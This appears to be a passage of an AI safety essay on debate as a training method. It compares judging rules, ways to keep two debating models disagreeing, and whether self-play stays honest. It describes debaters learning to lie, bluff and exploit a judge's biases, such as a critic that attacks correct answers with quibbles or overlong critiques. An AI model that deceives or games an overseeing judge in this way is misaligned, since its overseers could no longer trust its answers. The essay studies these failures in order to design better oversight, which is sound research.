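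The rule discourages explanation. A debater who splits a list nine times and states two sums each time makes 18 claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of looking false to the judge, rightly or wrongly, the debater has about a 17% chance of losing. Making these claims gains the debater nothing, because the judge doesn't believe sums it can't check. A debater who makes a bare assertion about a long list takes hardly any risk.

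School debating uses the opposite rule, under which a statement stands unless the opponent refutes it, and a refutation stands unless it is refuted in turn. This gives debaters a reason to make claims, but Demski quickly dismisses the rule because it rewards whoever speaks last.

A better rule would let the judge treat silence as evidence when the opponent had a real chance to object. The photograph game, where each player may reveal one pixel, already works this way. Irving and colleagues point out that Alice can state a pixel's colour without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob can win at once by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't, he is admitting that she told the truth.

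### What the judge can infer from silence

Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, proposed a rule of this kind in reply to Demski. Under his rule, how far the judge trusts unchallenged statements depends on how many rounds remain. With no rounds left, the judge makes its best guess from what the debaters have said. If *N* + 1 rounds are left and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a debate of *N* rounds, and answers accordingly. If a debater does challenge a statement, the debaters use the remaining rounds to settle that subclaim.

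For the list of numbers, the rule extends the judge's trust one level at a time. With no rounds left, the judge believes only sums of two numbers, which it can check. With one round left, it can also believe an unchallenged sum of four numbers, because if that sum were false, the opponent could have asked for the two halves and shown that one was wrong. With two rounds left, it can believe an unchallenged sum of eight numbers, and with nine rounds left, a sum of 1,024 numbers.

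This changes the debate that Demski imagined. The second debater says that the halves make 50 and 41. If the first debater neither challenges these figures nor supports its own total, the judge accepts them and the first debater loses. If it challenges the 50, the debate moves to that half of the list and eventually reaches a pair that the judge can add. Christiano expects debaters to give false support early in training and get away with it, until their opponents learn that they can win by challenging it.

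The rule also deals with much of the order effect without requiring the judge to forget anything. A judge who believes the first debater is right 99% of the time will still rule against it after adding 6 and 5 and getting 11. The evidence on that narrow point is far stronger than 99 to 1, and the verdict on it decides the debate.

Christiano acknowledges that the judge's assumption is false at the start of training, and that even at the end the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much by challenging. Two different answers can both survive a debate of a given length, and he calls how much someone should conclude from that "basically the open research question". He didn't think a lack of precision was holding the work back at the time. In practice, his team told judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable, and the debater whose arguments were simple enough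 to support conclusively usually won.

He also argues that honest judging follows from debate working, rather than the reverse. If debate works, the better answer always wins at equilibrium, so a judge who knows that debate works will honestly believe the winner. The argument that debate works therefore shouldn't rely on honest judging.

### The rules in use at OpenAI

Christiano referred Demski to the rules his team at OpenAI had reached by the end of 2019, which *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes in detail. People stood in for the AI debaters. One honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, and the other defended a clearly worse answer in whatever way worked. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form debates had been unreliable even with able, motivated judges who spent about an hour, because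 the dishonest debater would dodge questions and draw attention away from the weak parts of their case.

The new rules forced the debaters onto specific points:

1. Both debaters argue for their position at the same time, using two to four short claims.
2. Each may object to any part of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
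4. If a debater has challenged any objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which.
5. When the rounds run out, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides the final round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

In their example, a dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the primes up to 10 and then to those between 5 and 10, where the dishonest debater claims two and the honest one claims only one. The dishonest debater has left it unclear whether "between" includes 5, hoping to choose later. The honest debater can prevent this by cross-examination, which means questioning a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement. The copy says that 5 doesn't count, which leaves only 7. With human debaters, the team had to approximate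 cross-examination.

Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. This solves both problems with the honest judge. If one debater lies, the other must be the honest one, so a single proven lie outweighs any prior. And if both debaters agree on something, it must be true. In the list of eight numbers, they agree that the first four add up to 23 and that 2 and 8 add up to 10, so the judge only has to add 6 and 5 to decide between 44 and 45.

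The team acknowledges that the assumption is often false but argues that this doesn't matter for the equilibrium. If a judge who makes the assumption prefers an honest debater to every kind of dishonest one more than half the time, the best strategy is to be honest, regardless of how the judge rules between two liars.

How the judge chooses between two dishonest debaters may matter for training, because at first both will probably lie. Barnes and colleagues worry that their judge may reward complete honesty over dishonesty without reliably rewarding a debater for becoming less dishonest. The model would then have no gradual path to honest play. A commenter on their post replied that whoever lies more will tend to get caught first, which does give a gradient, although this may depend on judges punishing lies about irrelevant points.

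A simple example supports the reader's point, at least early in training. Suppose one debater lies in 20% of rounds and the other in 10%, independently, and that every lie is exposed. If only one debater lies in the first round that contains a lie, it is the more dishonest one about 69% of the time. Only 19% of five-round debates contain no lie. Later in training, when the rates have fallen to 2% and 1%, a lone first liar is still the more dishonest debater about 67% of the time, but 86% of five-round debates contain no lie. Each lie is still almost as informative about which debater is more dishonest, but lies have become rare, much as disagreements did in the two-answer game.

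### Concessions, penalties and the last round

A second difficulty is how the judge should interpret concessions. When a debate ends because the debaters have conceded every objection, the OpenAI judge assumes each objection would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues are fairly sure this is wrong. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and the dishonest one raises an objection that the judge would uphold only 15% of the time. Challenging it would stake the whole debate on it and reduce the honest debater's chance to 85%. If conceding leaves the chance at 88%, the honest debater should concede. The judge would then treat a bad objection as probably good. To interpret concessions correctly, the judge needs to know when debaters concede, but when they concede depends on how the judge will interpret concessions.

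Under the 2019 rules, moving to a subclaim also meant ignoring the original disagreement. Christiano reported that by July 2020 the team was working on rules that would return to the original question once the debaters had settled the subclaim. The debaters could then make new arguments or concede, and a debater who had made an untenable claim would eventually receive a penalty for it, on top of whatever it earned in the subclaim debate.

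*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a later version of the debate rules. The judge now decides which of two answers to a question is better, instead of whether a claim is true. A debater who wants to pursue a point must give up a small part of its score, which discourages it from repeating the same question. Debaters can also state probabilities, for which they get a score instead of a win or loss.

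The scores are there to stop a kind of exaggeration that verdicts reward. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score, which fits Barnes and Christiano's description, pays each debater the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 over its opponent when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average it is behind by about 0.09. A rare mistake can therefore outweigh many small wins, which is what a simple verdict fails to achieve late in training. (The update's main finding is more discouraging, namely that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.)

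Demski also objected that, under Christiano's proposal, the debaters know how long the debate will last. In the last round, a debater can say anything, because nobody can reply. In the round before, a debater can say anything that takes more than one reply to refute, and so on back to the start. Demski suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every round, so that a debater would always face the same expected amount of questioning. Random stopping would be hard to combine with Christiano's rule, because that rule requires the judge to know how many rounds remain.

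Christiano answered that a last-round bluff shouldn't work. If a debater says "X because Y and Z" with no rounds left, the judge should accept X only if Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident. Otherwise the judge stays uncertain about X and every claim that relied on it. A sensible debater therefore makes claims it can defend in the time remaining. He said much the same about circular arguments, which Demski feared might be too long for a debate to expose.

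This rule works well for arithmetic, where the final step is self-evident. When the final step isn't self-evident, the judge falls back on its prior, which late in training may again be that the first debater is usually right. So the rule protects against the order effect only in debates that end in a step the judge can check.

Demski said that the OpenAI document answered some but not all of his questions. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he still finds it strange for a judge to accept claims about huge computations until someone disproves them. The essay's points system lets the judge assess each statement as it comes, so a debater can lose points for lying even when their original answer was right.

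A debater has to lose more for being refuted (2 points) than it gains for refuting its opponent (1 point), because the debate may stop before anyone exposes a lie. It stops after each turn with some probability *s*, and if it continues, we assume the opponent is sure to refute a dishonest reply. With a loss of 1, a dishonest reply would score 1 − (1 − *s*) = *s* on average, so a debater would gain by lying. With a loss of 2, the average is 2*s* − 1, which is negative if *s* is below a half.

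But a judge who assesses every claim on its merits can't use the halving method, because it has no way to assess a claim about 512 numbers. Demski accepts that his version may handle only questions whose answers the judge could check once it had the right evidence. Rohin Shah, another researcher, objected in the comments that if a dishonest debater can always find a convincing reply, no scoring system can distinguish honesty from dishonesty. Demski then conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring to a zero-sum game.

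### Kosoy's defence of the honest judge

Kosoy thought that the judge should simply give an honest opinion, and that the problems had other solutions. If the model learns too little from verdicts early in training, developers can start by training it on human debates, or let it observe people until it can predict their behaviour, including how a judge would rule.

Kosoy, who had been picturing a yes-or-no question with assigned sides, also found it odd to have one debater choose the true answer and leave the other with a lie. If a coin decides who defends "yes", the judge starts with no reason to favour either debater, however good they become. If catching a lie then counts as 10-to-1 evidence against the liar, it reduces the liar's chance of being right from 50% to 9%. Demski agreed that this would greatly reduce his worries about honest judging. But he added that one could then no longer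 speak of a truth-telling equilibrium and could only ask whether debaters typically manage to expose false claims.

Kosoy also didn't think that debate has to deal with arguments too large for a person to follow. An AI system could still be extremely useful if it found answers much faster than people could and was able to explain them in full. The judge would never have to take half-sums on trust, and the dilemma over the long list wouldn't arise. But Kosoy worried that a sufficiently capable system might find strange ways to manipulate the judge.

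For debates where each side chooses its own answer, Kosoy suggested a graded reward. The judge states the probability that each answer is right, and each debater receives its own probability minus its opponent's. An honest judge can then penalise a lie without changing its mind about who is right. The table compares this with a simple verdict that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, assuming that exactly one answer is right and that the first debater tells a single lie worth 10 to 1:

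| First debater's chance of being right | Chance after the lie | Cost of the lie, simple verdict | Cost of the lie, graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 2 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 91% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 0 | 0.018 |

With a graded reward, the lie always carries some penalty. But in the lower rows, the penalty shrinks about tenfold each time the first debater's error rate falls tenfold, so the incentive to stay honest still fades. The incentive also depends on the judge accurately reporting small changes in confidence, which people may find hard.

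Kosoy then noticed that the judge can become biased even when neither debater goes first. As the model improves, the judge may get used to giving both answers high scores and stop examining the arguments and evidence. This differs from the order effect because the judge doesn't favour either debater and may not be reasoning correctly from the evidence.

If the judge stopped examining most arguments, it would weaken a training signal that is already weak. In the two-answer toy model, suppose the judge is right 75% of the time when it examines the arguments, but late in training it examines only one disagreement in five and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy drops to 55%, which cuts the remaining gradient to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The judge would have little reason to notice, because nearly every answer it accepts without checking is a good one. Kosoy did not expect this in a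 yes-or-no debate with assigned sides, where the judge doesn't know in advance which side is right and so has to keep reading.

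## Which changes keep disagreement informative, and what do they cost?

Most of the proposed fixes come from the 2020 discussion, and a few from the 2018 paper. Some make the two copies disagree more often. Others use rules that require disagreement and try to keep the judge open-minded. This helps with the arguments, but an open-minded judge does not change the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from how rarely the model tries a different answer.

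### Redrawing the answers until they differ

Rohin Shah suggested rejection sampling, which means throwing away every pair of identical answers and drawing again. Before each debate, a person or a model would check whether the two answers were the same.

Dividing the toy model's expected gradient, *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1), by the share of debates with a disagreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), gives the gradient per debate once the agreements are gone:

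(2*q* − 1)/2

With a judge who is right three times in four, this is 0.25 at every value of *p*, while an ordinary debate at *p* = 0.99 yields 0.005. But the developer has to draw an average of 1/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) pairs of answers to find one worth debating, which is about 6 pairs at *p* = 0.9, 50 at *p* = 0.99 and 500 at *p* = 0.999.

The discarded debates would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so the model learns no more per pair of answers than before. The developer saves what it would have spent on arguing and judging them. With a human judge, that is probably most of the total cost, but the saving is smaller when the opening answer is the longest part, such as a full solution to a mathematics problem.

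Shah thought that if nearly all the answers matched, training was probably finished. Demski replied that the copies may also agree early in training, on a bad answer. The toy model supports this, since a useful pair also takes 50 draws at *p* = 0.01. But the remaining debates soon distinguish the two cases. If the model's usual answer wins most of eleven such debates, we can be about 97% confident that it is the good one, assuming the two cases were equally likely beforehand. Without redrawing, getting those eleven disagreements would have taken more than 500 full debates.

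Shah also mentioned moving on to a new question when the answers match. Demski objected that the model would then learn nothing about the questions on which its copies agree. In the toy model, a question at *p* = 0.5 would get about 25 times as many debates as one at *p* = 0.99 or *p* = 0.01. Having fewer debates is sensible at 0.99, but not at 0.01, where the model most needs correcting. Keeping the same question and redrawing only the answers avoids this imbalance.

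Two kinds of error become more harmful. One is failing to recognize that two answers are the same. Suppose the checker wrongly marks 1% of matching pairs as different, perhaps because one answer is "Bali" and the other is "a beach holiday in Bali". At *p* = 0.99, a third of the debates that get through then involve no real disagreement. At *p* = 0.999, more than four in five do.

The other is a mistake by the judge. On a question where the judge is right only 45% of the time, training pushes the model towards the bad answer. At *p* = 0.99 the gradient in an ordinary debate is only −0.001, so a model that already has the good answer loses it slowly. Redrawing strengthens the gradient to −0.05, which removes the protection that fading feedback gives good answers against a bad judge.

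### Drawing rare answers on purpose

For cases where disagreement is too rare even for this, Shah suggested importance sampling. The developer draws answers from a substitute distribution in which rare answers come up often. To keep the average update the same, the developer multiplies each update by the probability of its answers under the model and divides by their probability under the substitute.

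If *p* = 0.99 and the substitute gives good and bad answers equally often, the copies disagree in half of all debates. Each of the two possible disagreements has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 under the model itself and 0.25 under the substitute, so its update gets a weight of about 0.04. The average gradient is still 0.005, but it comes from many small updates instead of a few large ones. An equally reliable estimate of it takes about one twenty-ninth as many debates.

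Shah's condition was that the developer can work out the model's original probability for any answer. This is easy for a single word, but the weight for a long answer is a product over hundreds of tokens, so most weights are close to zero and a few are enormous, which brings the noise back. The substitute also has to contain the good answer. That is no problem with two known options, but on a hard open question perhaps nobody knows which rare answer to draw more often.

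Demski's worry is that a network will learn to ignore noise that the developer feeds into it. This is less of a concern here because the substitute distribution operates outside the network. Demski said he had forgotten about importance sampling and that some version of it would probably work.

### Paying for variety

Redrawing changes how often the model debates its answers, but not which answers gain. In the earlier example with three answers, the model gave a mediocre one 90% of the time, a worse one 9.9% and the best one 0.1%. Redrawing makes every push about five and a half times as large. But the best answer still appears in only about 1% of the debates, and it still becomes less likely as the mediocre one becomes more likely.

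An entropy bonus does change the direction. It adds to the reward a weight *w* times the entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over its options. Shah proposed it to give debaters a reason to say different things, with the weight falling to zero as training goes on. He thought the whole difficulty was an ordinary exploration problem that simple tricks like this would solve.

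With *w* = 0.25, the push on the mediocre answer falls from 0.044 to about −0.007, so it stops crowding out the others. The push on the best answer rises from 0.0005 to about 0.002. The worse answer also gets a small upward push, because the bonus rewards variety regardless of quality.

With two answers, the gradient including the bonus is

*p*(1 − *p*) × [(2*q* − 1) − *w* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))]

Training settles where the bracket is zero, which is at *p* = 0.88 for *w* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.75. The copies then disagree in 21% of debates for as long as the bonus lasts, but the model also gives the bad answer 12% of the time. On a question where the judge is right only 55% of the time, the same bonus keeps *p* at 0.60. Lowering the weight lets accuracy recover, but the disagreements then disappear. The bonus therefore postpones the fading of the judge's feedback, which is useful if the model finds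 the good answer in the meantime.

The bonus is better at preventing early agreement than at undoing it. At *p* = 0.01 it makes the gradient only about three times as large, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) multiplies the bonus as well. In a language model, the easiest way to raise entropy may be to say "Alaska" in many different wordings. A developer who wanted answers that differ in meaning would again need a way to recognise when two answers are the same.

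### Hiding who answered first

If the debaters answer in turn and the second may not repeat the first answer, they always disagree, but the judge learns to side with whoever answered first. Demski's remedy was to keep this order but hide it from the judge. The judge then starts at even odds between the two answers, however good the model has become, so catching a debater in a lie can change the verdict again.

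Demski thought this mostly solved his problem, but the debaters may find ways to reveal the order. One debater could say, "Your answer is the sort someone would choose after seeing mine." An honest judge should give that remark some weight if it is convincing.

How much damage this does depends on how strong the clue is. If first answers are right 99% of the time and a remark is 4-to-1 evidence that Alice answered first, the judge gives her a 79% chance of being right. Catching her in a lie that is 10-to-1 evidence against her lowers that to 28%, and she loses. If the clue is instead 99-to-1 evidence, she starts at 98% and the same lie only lowers her to 83%, so she wins and the old problem returns.

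Debaters could provide evidence that strong if each had access to the other's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it works. Irving and colleagues suggest giving them this access, and expect it to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But Alice could then show that Bob had seen her answer before choosing his own, so developers would have to choose between hiding the order and exposing lies this way.

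Hiding the order also doesn't change the second debater's incentives. If the first answer is the best one, the second debater still has to defend a worse one, and training makes it better at doing so.

### A secret coin

Kosoy extended the idea to four agents. First, a coin toss makes one of the two answerers, A1 and A2, the proponent and the other the opponent. A1 and A2 see the result, but the debaters, B1 and B2, and the judge don't. A1 and A2 each give an answer and then leave. B1 and B2 then debate the two answers, with B1 defending A1's and B2 defending A2's.

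At the end, the judge gives a probability that each answer is right. Writing *c*₁ for A1's answer and *c*₂ for A2's, the rewards are:

| Proponent | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | *c*₁ | −*c*₁ | *c*₁ − *c*₂ | *c*₂ − *c*₁ |
| A2 | −*c*₂ | *c*₂ | *c*₁ − *c*₂ | *c*₂ − *c*₁ |

The proponent is rewarded when the judge believes its answer. The opponent is rewarded when the judge doubts the proponent's answer, and gets nothing for having its own believed. Suppose A1 is the proponent and gives the right answer. If A2 gives the same answer, the judge might assign it a probability of 0.95, and A2 scores −0.95. If A2 instead gives a convincing wrong answer that lowers the judge's probability for A1's answer to 0.8, A2 scores −0.8. A2 scores higher by disagreeing, so the debate doesn't need a rule against agreement to give it a reason to differ.

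The judge cannot learn to favour either position, because the coin flip determines each time which answer is the sincere one. Kosoy would let B1 and B2 inspect each other's internals but not those of A1 and A2, so that neither could prove whose answer was the decoy. B1 and B2 could still use their shared activations to detect each other's lies. However, B1 could still point out that an answer looks like a decoy, and Kosoy claims only that the judge "ostensibly" remains unbiased.

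The scheme still rewards a debater for misleading the judge, and once the proponent is nearly always right, the opponent mostly practises doing that. It also requires the judge to give two probabilities instead of a verdict. The usual factor *p*(1 − *p*) still applies to the proponent's choice of answer, since nothing in the scheme makes the proponent try rare answers.

### Assigned sides

Tossing a coin to decide which debater defends which answer, as Kosoy suggested, is a simpler way to keep the judge at even odds. The debaters can't agree on an answer, and nobody has to keep a secret. Demski liked this option for questions with a fixed list of answers.

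The reward can still become uninformative. If the honest side wins 99% of debates, a debater's result depends almost entirely on which side the coin assigns it. In about 92% of groups of eight attempts to defend the right answer, every attempt wins, so a method such as GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. This is less worrying than a long run of draws, because it happens only when the judge is nearly always right.

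The main objection to assigning debaters their answers is that one of them must defend a falsehood, which the 2018 paper wanted to avoid. Current prompts openly encourage debaters to put winning first. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tells them that winning is the primary objective and recommends "persuasive rhetoric" alongside logic. One reply is that the opponent gets the same practice at exposing falsehoods. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, training on assigned answers raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points, so on those reading questions the practice at lying didn't outweigh the practice at catching lies.

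Letting debaters choose their side has problems too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then asked each model which side it would like to defend before a judge whose described character conflicted with its view. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like, but did so much less often when the description was left out. They were also more persuasive when they defended their original view. If this carries over to factual questions, a debater defending a false answer starts at a disadvantage, as debate requires.

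A coin toss gives the judge an open mind only if the judge has no opinion on the question, and the same experiments suggest that it often has one. When the judge, a weaker language model, ruled 24 times on the same scenario, with different models arguing each side, it chose the same side about 85% of the time. Carro and colleagues attribute much of this to the judge's prior beliefs. Their questions had no correct answers, so we can't tell how many of the verdicts were mistakes, but most of them hardly depended on which models were arguing.

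Assigning sides also works badly for open questions. Misha Yagudin pointed out to Demski that yes-or-no questions are seldom as simple as they look. The answer to "Should I go to Bali?" may depend on the person's passport. For many questions, the most useful answer is that they rest on a false assumption, which neither "yes" nor "no" can express. The debaters may then spend their time arguing about what the question means and learn little about its subject. A longer list of answers helps only if it includes the best one, and perhaps nobody knows enough to write that list for the questions debate is supposed to handle.

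### Answering different questions

Scott Garrabrant, another participant in these discussions, asked why the debaters need to address the same question. If Alice defends a claim about vacations and Bob defends one about irrigation, their answers can't coincide, and the judge can decide whose case was more persuasive. Demski thought this completely resolved his concern about agreement, although he warned that his account of the idea left out some of Garrabrant's reasons.

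The game builds on the rules of Barnes and colleagues, who had noticed that debates went worse when the dishonest debater laid out the framework and the honest one could only attack it. Their rules therefore make both debaters build a case and attack the other's. In Garrabrant's version there are four roles:

- one player defends claim A and another criticises that defence;
- one player defends claim B and another criticises that defence.

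A's defender and B's critic are on one team, and B's defender and A's critic are on the other. The judge decides which team did better.

A model trained this way has learned to defend claims, but users want answers. Garrabrant's solution is to word the claim so that it contains a request. The user asks the model to defend the claim that it will convince them that the first forecast in its defence is the best one for tomorrow's weather. To defend the claim, the model has to choose a forecast and argue for it. If training includes claims of this kind, the reward depends on which answer the model chooses, which never happens when the model is assigned a side. The model also doesn't have to defend a falsehood, since it can pick a forecast it believes.

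Having the debaters defend unrelated claims makes the judge's comparison harder. Demski replied that the same difficulty is present in the usual game, where both debaters answer one question, but is less visible. If the question is about large-scale irrigation, one answer might be about fluid mechanics and the other about who should benefit from state-funded canals. The judge would struggle to say whether these are different answers, let alone whether both could be right. With unrelated claims, the judge avoids both problems and only has to compare the arguments. Shah agreed that this comparison may be hard in either case, but still thought that a shared question makes it meaningfully easier.

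Luck also affects the result more. A team that has to defend "Bali is colder than Alaska" will probably lose however well it argues, so its reward depends more on which side it was given than on its skill. The developer can repeat the debate with the teams swapped, which doubles the number of debates, or compare each result with the average for that claim, which requires debating every claim many times.

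Kosoy pointed out that different questions don't cure a judge who has grown used to good answers and stopped checking.

### A critic who always objects

Only Alice gives an answer in the proposer-critic game, so there is no second answer that could match hers. The game works for open questions and needs no coin or secret.

But at *p* = 0.99, 990 of 1,000 solutions are right, so late in training Bob, as critic, is almost always practicing how to make the judge reject correct answers. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, Bob often conceded at first but rarely did later. He learned, among other strategies, to complain about ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real. This seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but it sometimes earned him a fraction of the reward.

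The usual defence is that only Alice's answer matters. If the judge accepts a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, the gradient on Alice's choice of answer is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones without Bob, but 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones with him. Bob's presence makes the judge reject half of all right answers, but Alice learns faster because the gap between the two acceptance rates grows from 0.3 to 0.4. Bob does harm when he lowers the acceptance rate for right answers by more than he lowers the rate for wrong ones. If he wins every debate, both rates are zero and Alice learns nothing.

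In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, which had no word limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, but they also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly, which the researchers consider a real loss. Another option is to let Bob agree without penalty, but a preliminary trial that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

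Rewarding Bob according to the truth would be better still, but it requires knowing the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues tried this with an answer key and a fixed set of solutions, and Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. So even a critic rewarded for correct verdicts may get a weak training signal if the judge is weak.

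A critic also has to know something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debates on code and logic without training the debaters. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work much less often once a critic had spoken.

### Simultaneous moves, both orders and graded scores

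Irving and colleagues also list adjustments in their 2018 paper, but most are meant to remove an advantage for whoever speaks first or last, so they address the problem of agreement only indirectly.

With simultaneous moves, each debater writes its next statement before seeing the other's, so neither has the last word and the judge has no first answer to favour. Irving and colleagues warn that the game may be noisier and harder to learn. Players who move in turn and see everything each have a best move, but when they move together, the best strategy may be to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a model has to learn the right probabilities. Simultaneous answers also bring back the draws, because neither debater can deliberately avoid an answer it hasn't seen.

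Model judges do favor the debater who has the last word. Carro and colleagues ran debates in which the second speaker could reply to the first within each round. In five of the six pairings of models, the second speaker won far more than half of the 290 debates. This runs against Demski's order effect, but the judge in these debates had no record of earlier ones.

Playing both orders cancels this kind of advantage without requiring the debaters to speak simultaneously. They hold two debates, swapping places in between, and the judge decides who did better overall. The judge has twice as much to read. If the speeches are simultaneous, one debate is enough, and the judge can read it twice with the speeches in opposite orders. Carro and colleagues did this, using 24 judgements per scenario instead of 12. They couldn't do it for debates where the debaters took turns, because the replies would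 have come before the speeches they answered.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows how much judging the practice requires during training. A small language model writes eight arguments about a moral question, then judges every pair in both orders. There are 28 pairs, so each question takes 56 judgements. If the preferred argument changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. A tie matters less here than in a two-player debate, because each argument is also compared with six others and can still end up with a better or worse total than the rest.

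Irving and colleagues also mention komi, the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go to make up for moving second. A judge who gives scores could add a similar bonus for the disadvantaged debater, but the developer would have to keep adjusting it as the advantage changed.

Graded scores can also discourage bluffing. The judge gives Alice any score from −1 to 1, and Bob gets the negative of it. In Go, a player who is behind will start risky fights, because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. A losing debater has the same reason to bluff when the judge only picks a winner. Suppose that, from a weak position, honest play wins 20% of the time and a bluff wins 30%. If only winning counts, the bluff is better. With graded scores, honest play might average −0.2 because it usually loses narrowly, while the bluff earns 0.2 when it works and −1 when the opponent exposes it, for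 an average of −0.64.

Finer scores also keep some penalty on lies that wouldn't change the verdict, as with Kosoy's graded reward. They don't help when both debaters give the same answer, because the effects on the shared answer still cancel.

### Comparing the fixes

The table assumes a judge who is better than chance. "Honest equilibrium" means that both debaters do best by giving and defending true answers, unless the entry names only one of them.

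| Fix | Signal late in training | Honest equilibrium | Open questions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing answers | Strong in every debate held | Yes | Yes, if a checker can recognise matching answers | 50 pairs of answers per debate at *p* = 0.99, 500 at *p* = 0.999 |
| Entropy bonus | Lasts as long as the bonus | Only after the bonus ends | Partly, since rewording also earns the bonus | Wrong answers stay in use |
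| Hiding who answered first | Judge stays open; choice of answer still fades | First debater only | Yes | No shared activations; order may leak |
| Secret coin | Judge stays open; choice of answer still fades | Proponent only | Yes | Four agents and two probabilities per debate |
| Assigned sides | Arguments only, until the honest side nearly always wins | No | Poor | One side always defends a falsehood |
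| Different questions | No draws, but the judge may stop checking | Only if claims leave the answer open | Yes | Harder comparisons and more luck |
| Proposer-critic | Critic keeps objecting; choice of answer still fades | Proposer only | Yes | Critic learns to attack correct answers |
| Simultaneous moves | Fades as the answers converge | Yes, with draws | Yes | Harder to learn |
| Both orders | No help when answers match | Depends on the tie rule | Yes | Twice the judging |
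| Graded scores | Small penalties survive but shrink | Yes, if the scores are accurate | Yes | Finer judgements |

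## Does self-play stay at the honest equilibrium, and how would one know?

A debate game can have an honest equilibrium that training never reaches, or reaches and then leaves. Irving and colleagues feared that it might leave through a cycle of forgetting:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and along the way they learn to point out flaws.
2. Once they are honest, they forget how to point out flaws, or at least how to point out lies.
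3. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

The second step is plausible because training makes debaters better at exposing lies only when there are lies to expose. Over 10,000 debates, they get about 1,000 chances to practise if debaters lie in 10% of them, but only about ten if debaters lie in 0.1%.

Lack of practice alone doesn't remove a skill. In the toy models above, a preference that gets no updates stays where it is. But a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training on honest debates can also change how it would respond to a lie.

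Something like this may have happened in Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a strong Go program by self-play and then trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent kept playing until the board was almost full. The program then passed, predicting a win with high confidence, and lost under the scoring rules that computers use. The researchers' best guess is that the program had seen boards like this only at the very start of self-play and had forgotten that they lead to a loss.

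### An inspection game

A debater may also stop looking for lies because looking puts it at a disadvantage. Under a word limit, testing the opponent's claims leaves a debater fewer words for its own case. Under the rules that Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020, a debater also loses part of its score for pursuing a point.

Game theorists study this kind of situation as an inspection game. It is only an analogy for debate, with invented payoffs and two choices per player. A speaker lies or tells the truth while a checker decides whether to check:

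| | Checker checks | Checker doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker lies | speaker −4, checker +9 | speaker +1, checker 0 |
| Speaker is honest | speaker 0, checker −1 | speaker 0, checker 0 |

The checker loses 1 point by checking and gains 10 for catching a lie. If the speaker lies with probability *x*, checking gives the checker 10*x* − 1 points on average, so the checker is indifferent when *x* = 0.1. If the checker checks with probability *y*, lying gives the speaker (1 − *y*) − 4*y* = 1 − 5*y* points on average, so the speaker is indifferent when *y* = 0.2. At the only equilibrium, the speaker lies 10% of the time and the checker checks 20% of the time.

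Full honesty isn't stable. If nobody checks, a lie would gain 1 every time, and if the checker does check, it could do better by stopping.

Harsher punishment doesn't reduce the lying. If a caught lie lowered the speaker's payoff by 9 instead of 4, the checker would check only 10% of the time, and the speaker would still lie 10% of the time. The rate of lying depends on the checker's payoffs, so a smaller deduction for checking would reduce it. If the deduction were 0.5 per check, lying would fall to 5%.

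If checking had no downside for the checker, an honest equilibrium would exist. The checker would benefit from checking whenever there was any lying, so it would check more and more until lying no longer helped the liar and died out. After that, the checker would gain nothing from checking, so its rate could slip below 20% through forgetting without hurting it until the lies came back. In this analogy, then, the 2018 cycle requires either a downside to exposing lies or some forgetting. A language model debating under a word limit could easily have both.

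### Why learning can go round in circles

The inspection game has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random between their options. Players who learn by small steps may circle such an equilibrium without settling on it, even if they forget nothing.

The standard example is matching pennies. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. If Alice starts to favour heads, Bob gains by favouring tails. Alice then moves towards tails, Bob moves towards heads, and the cycle repeats.

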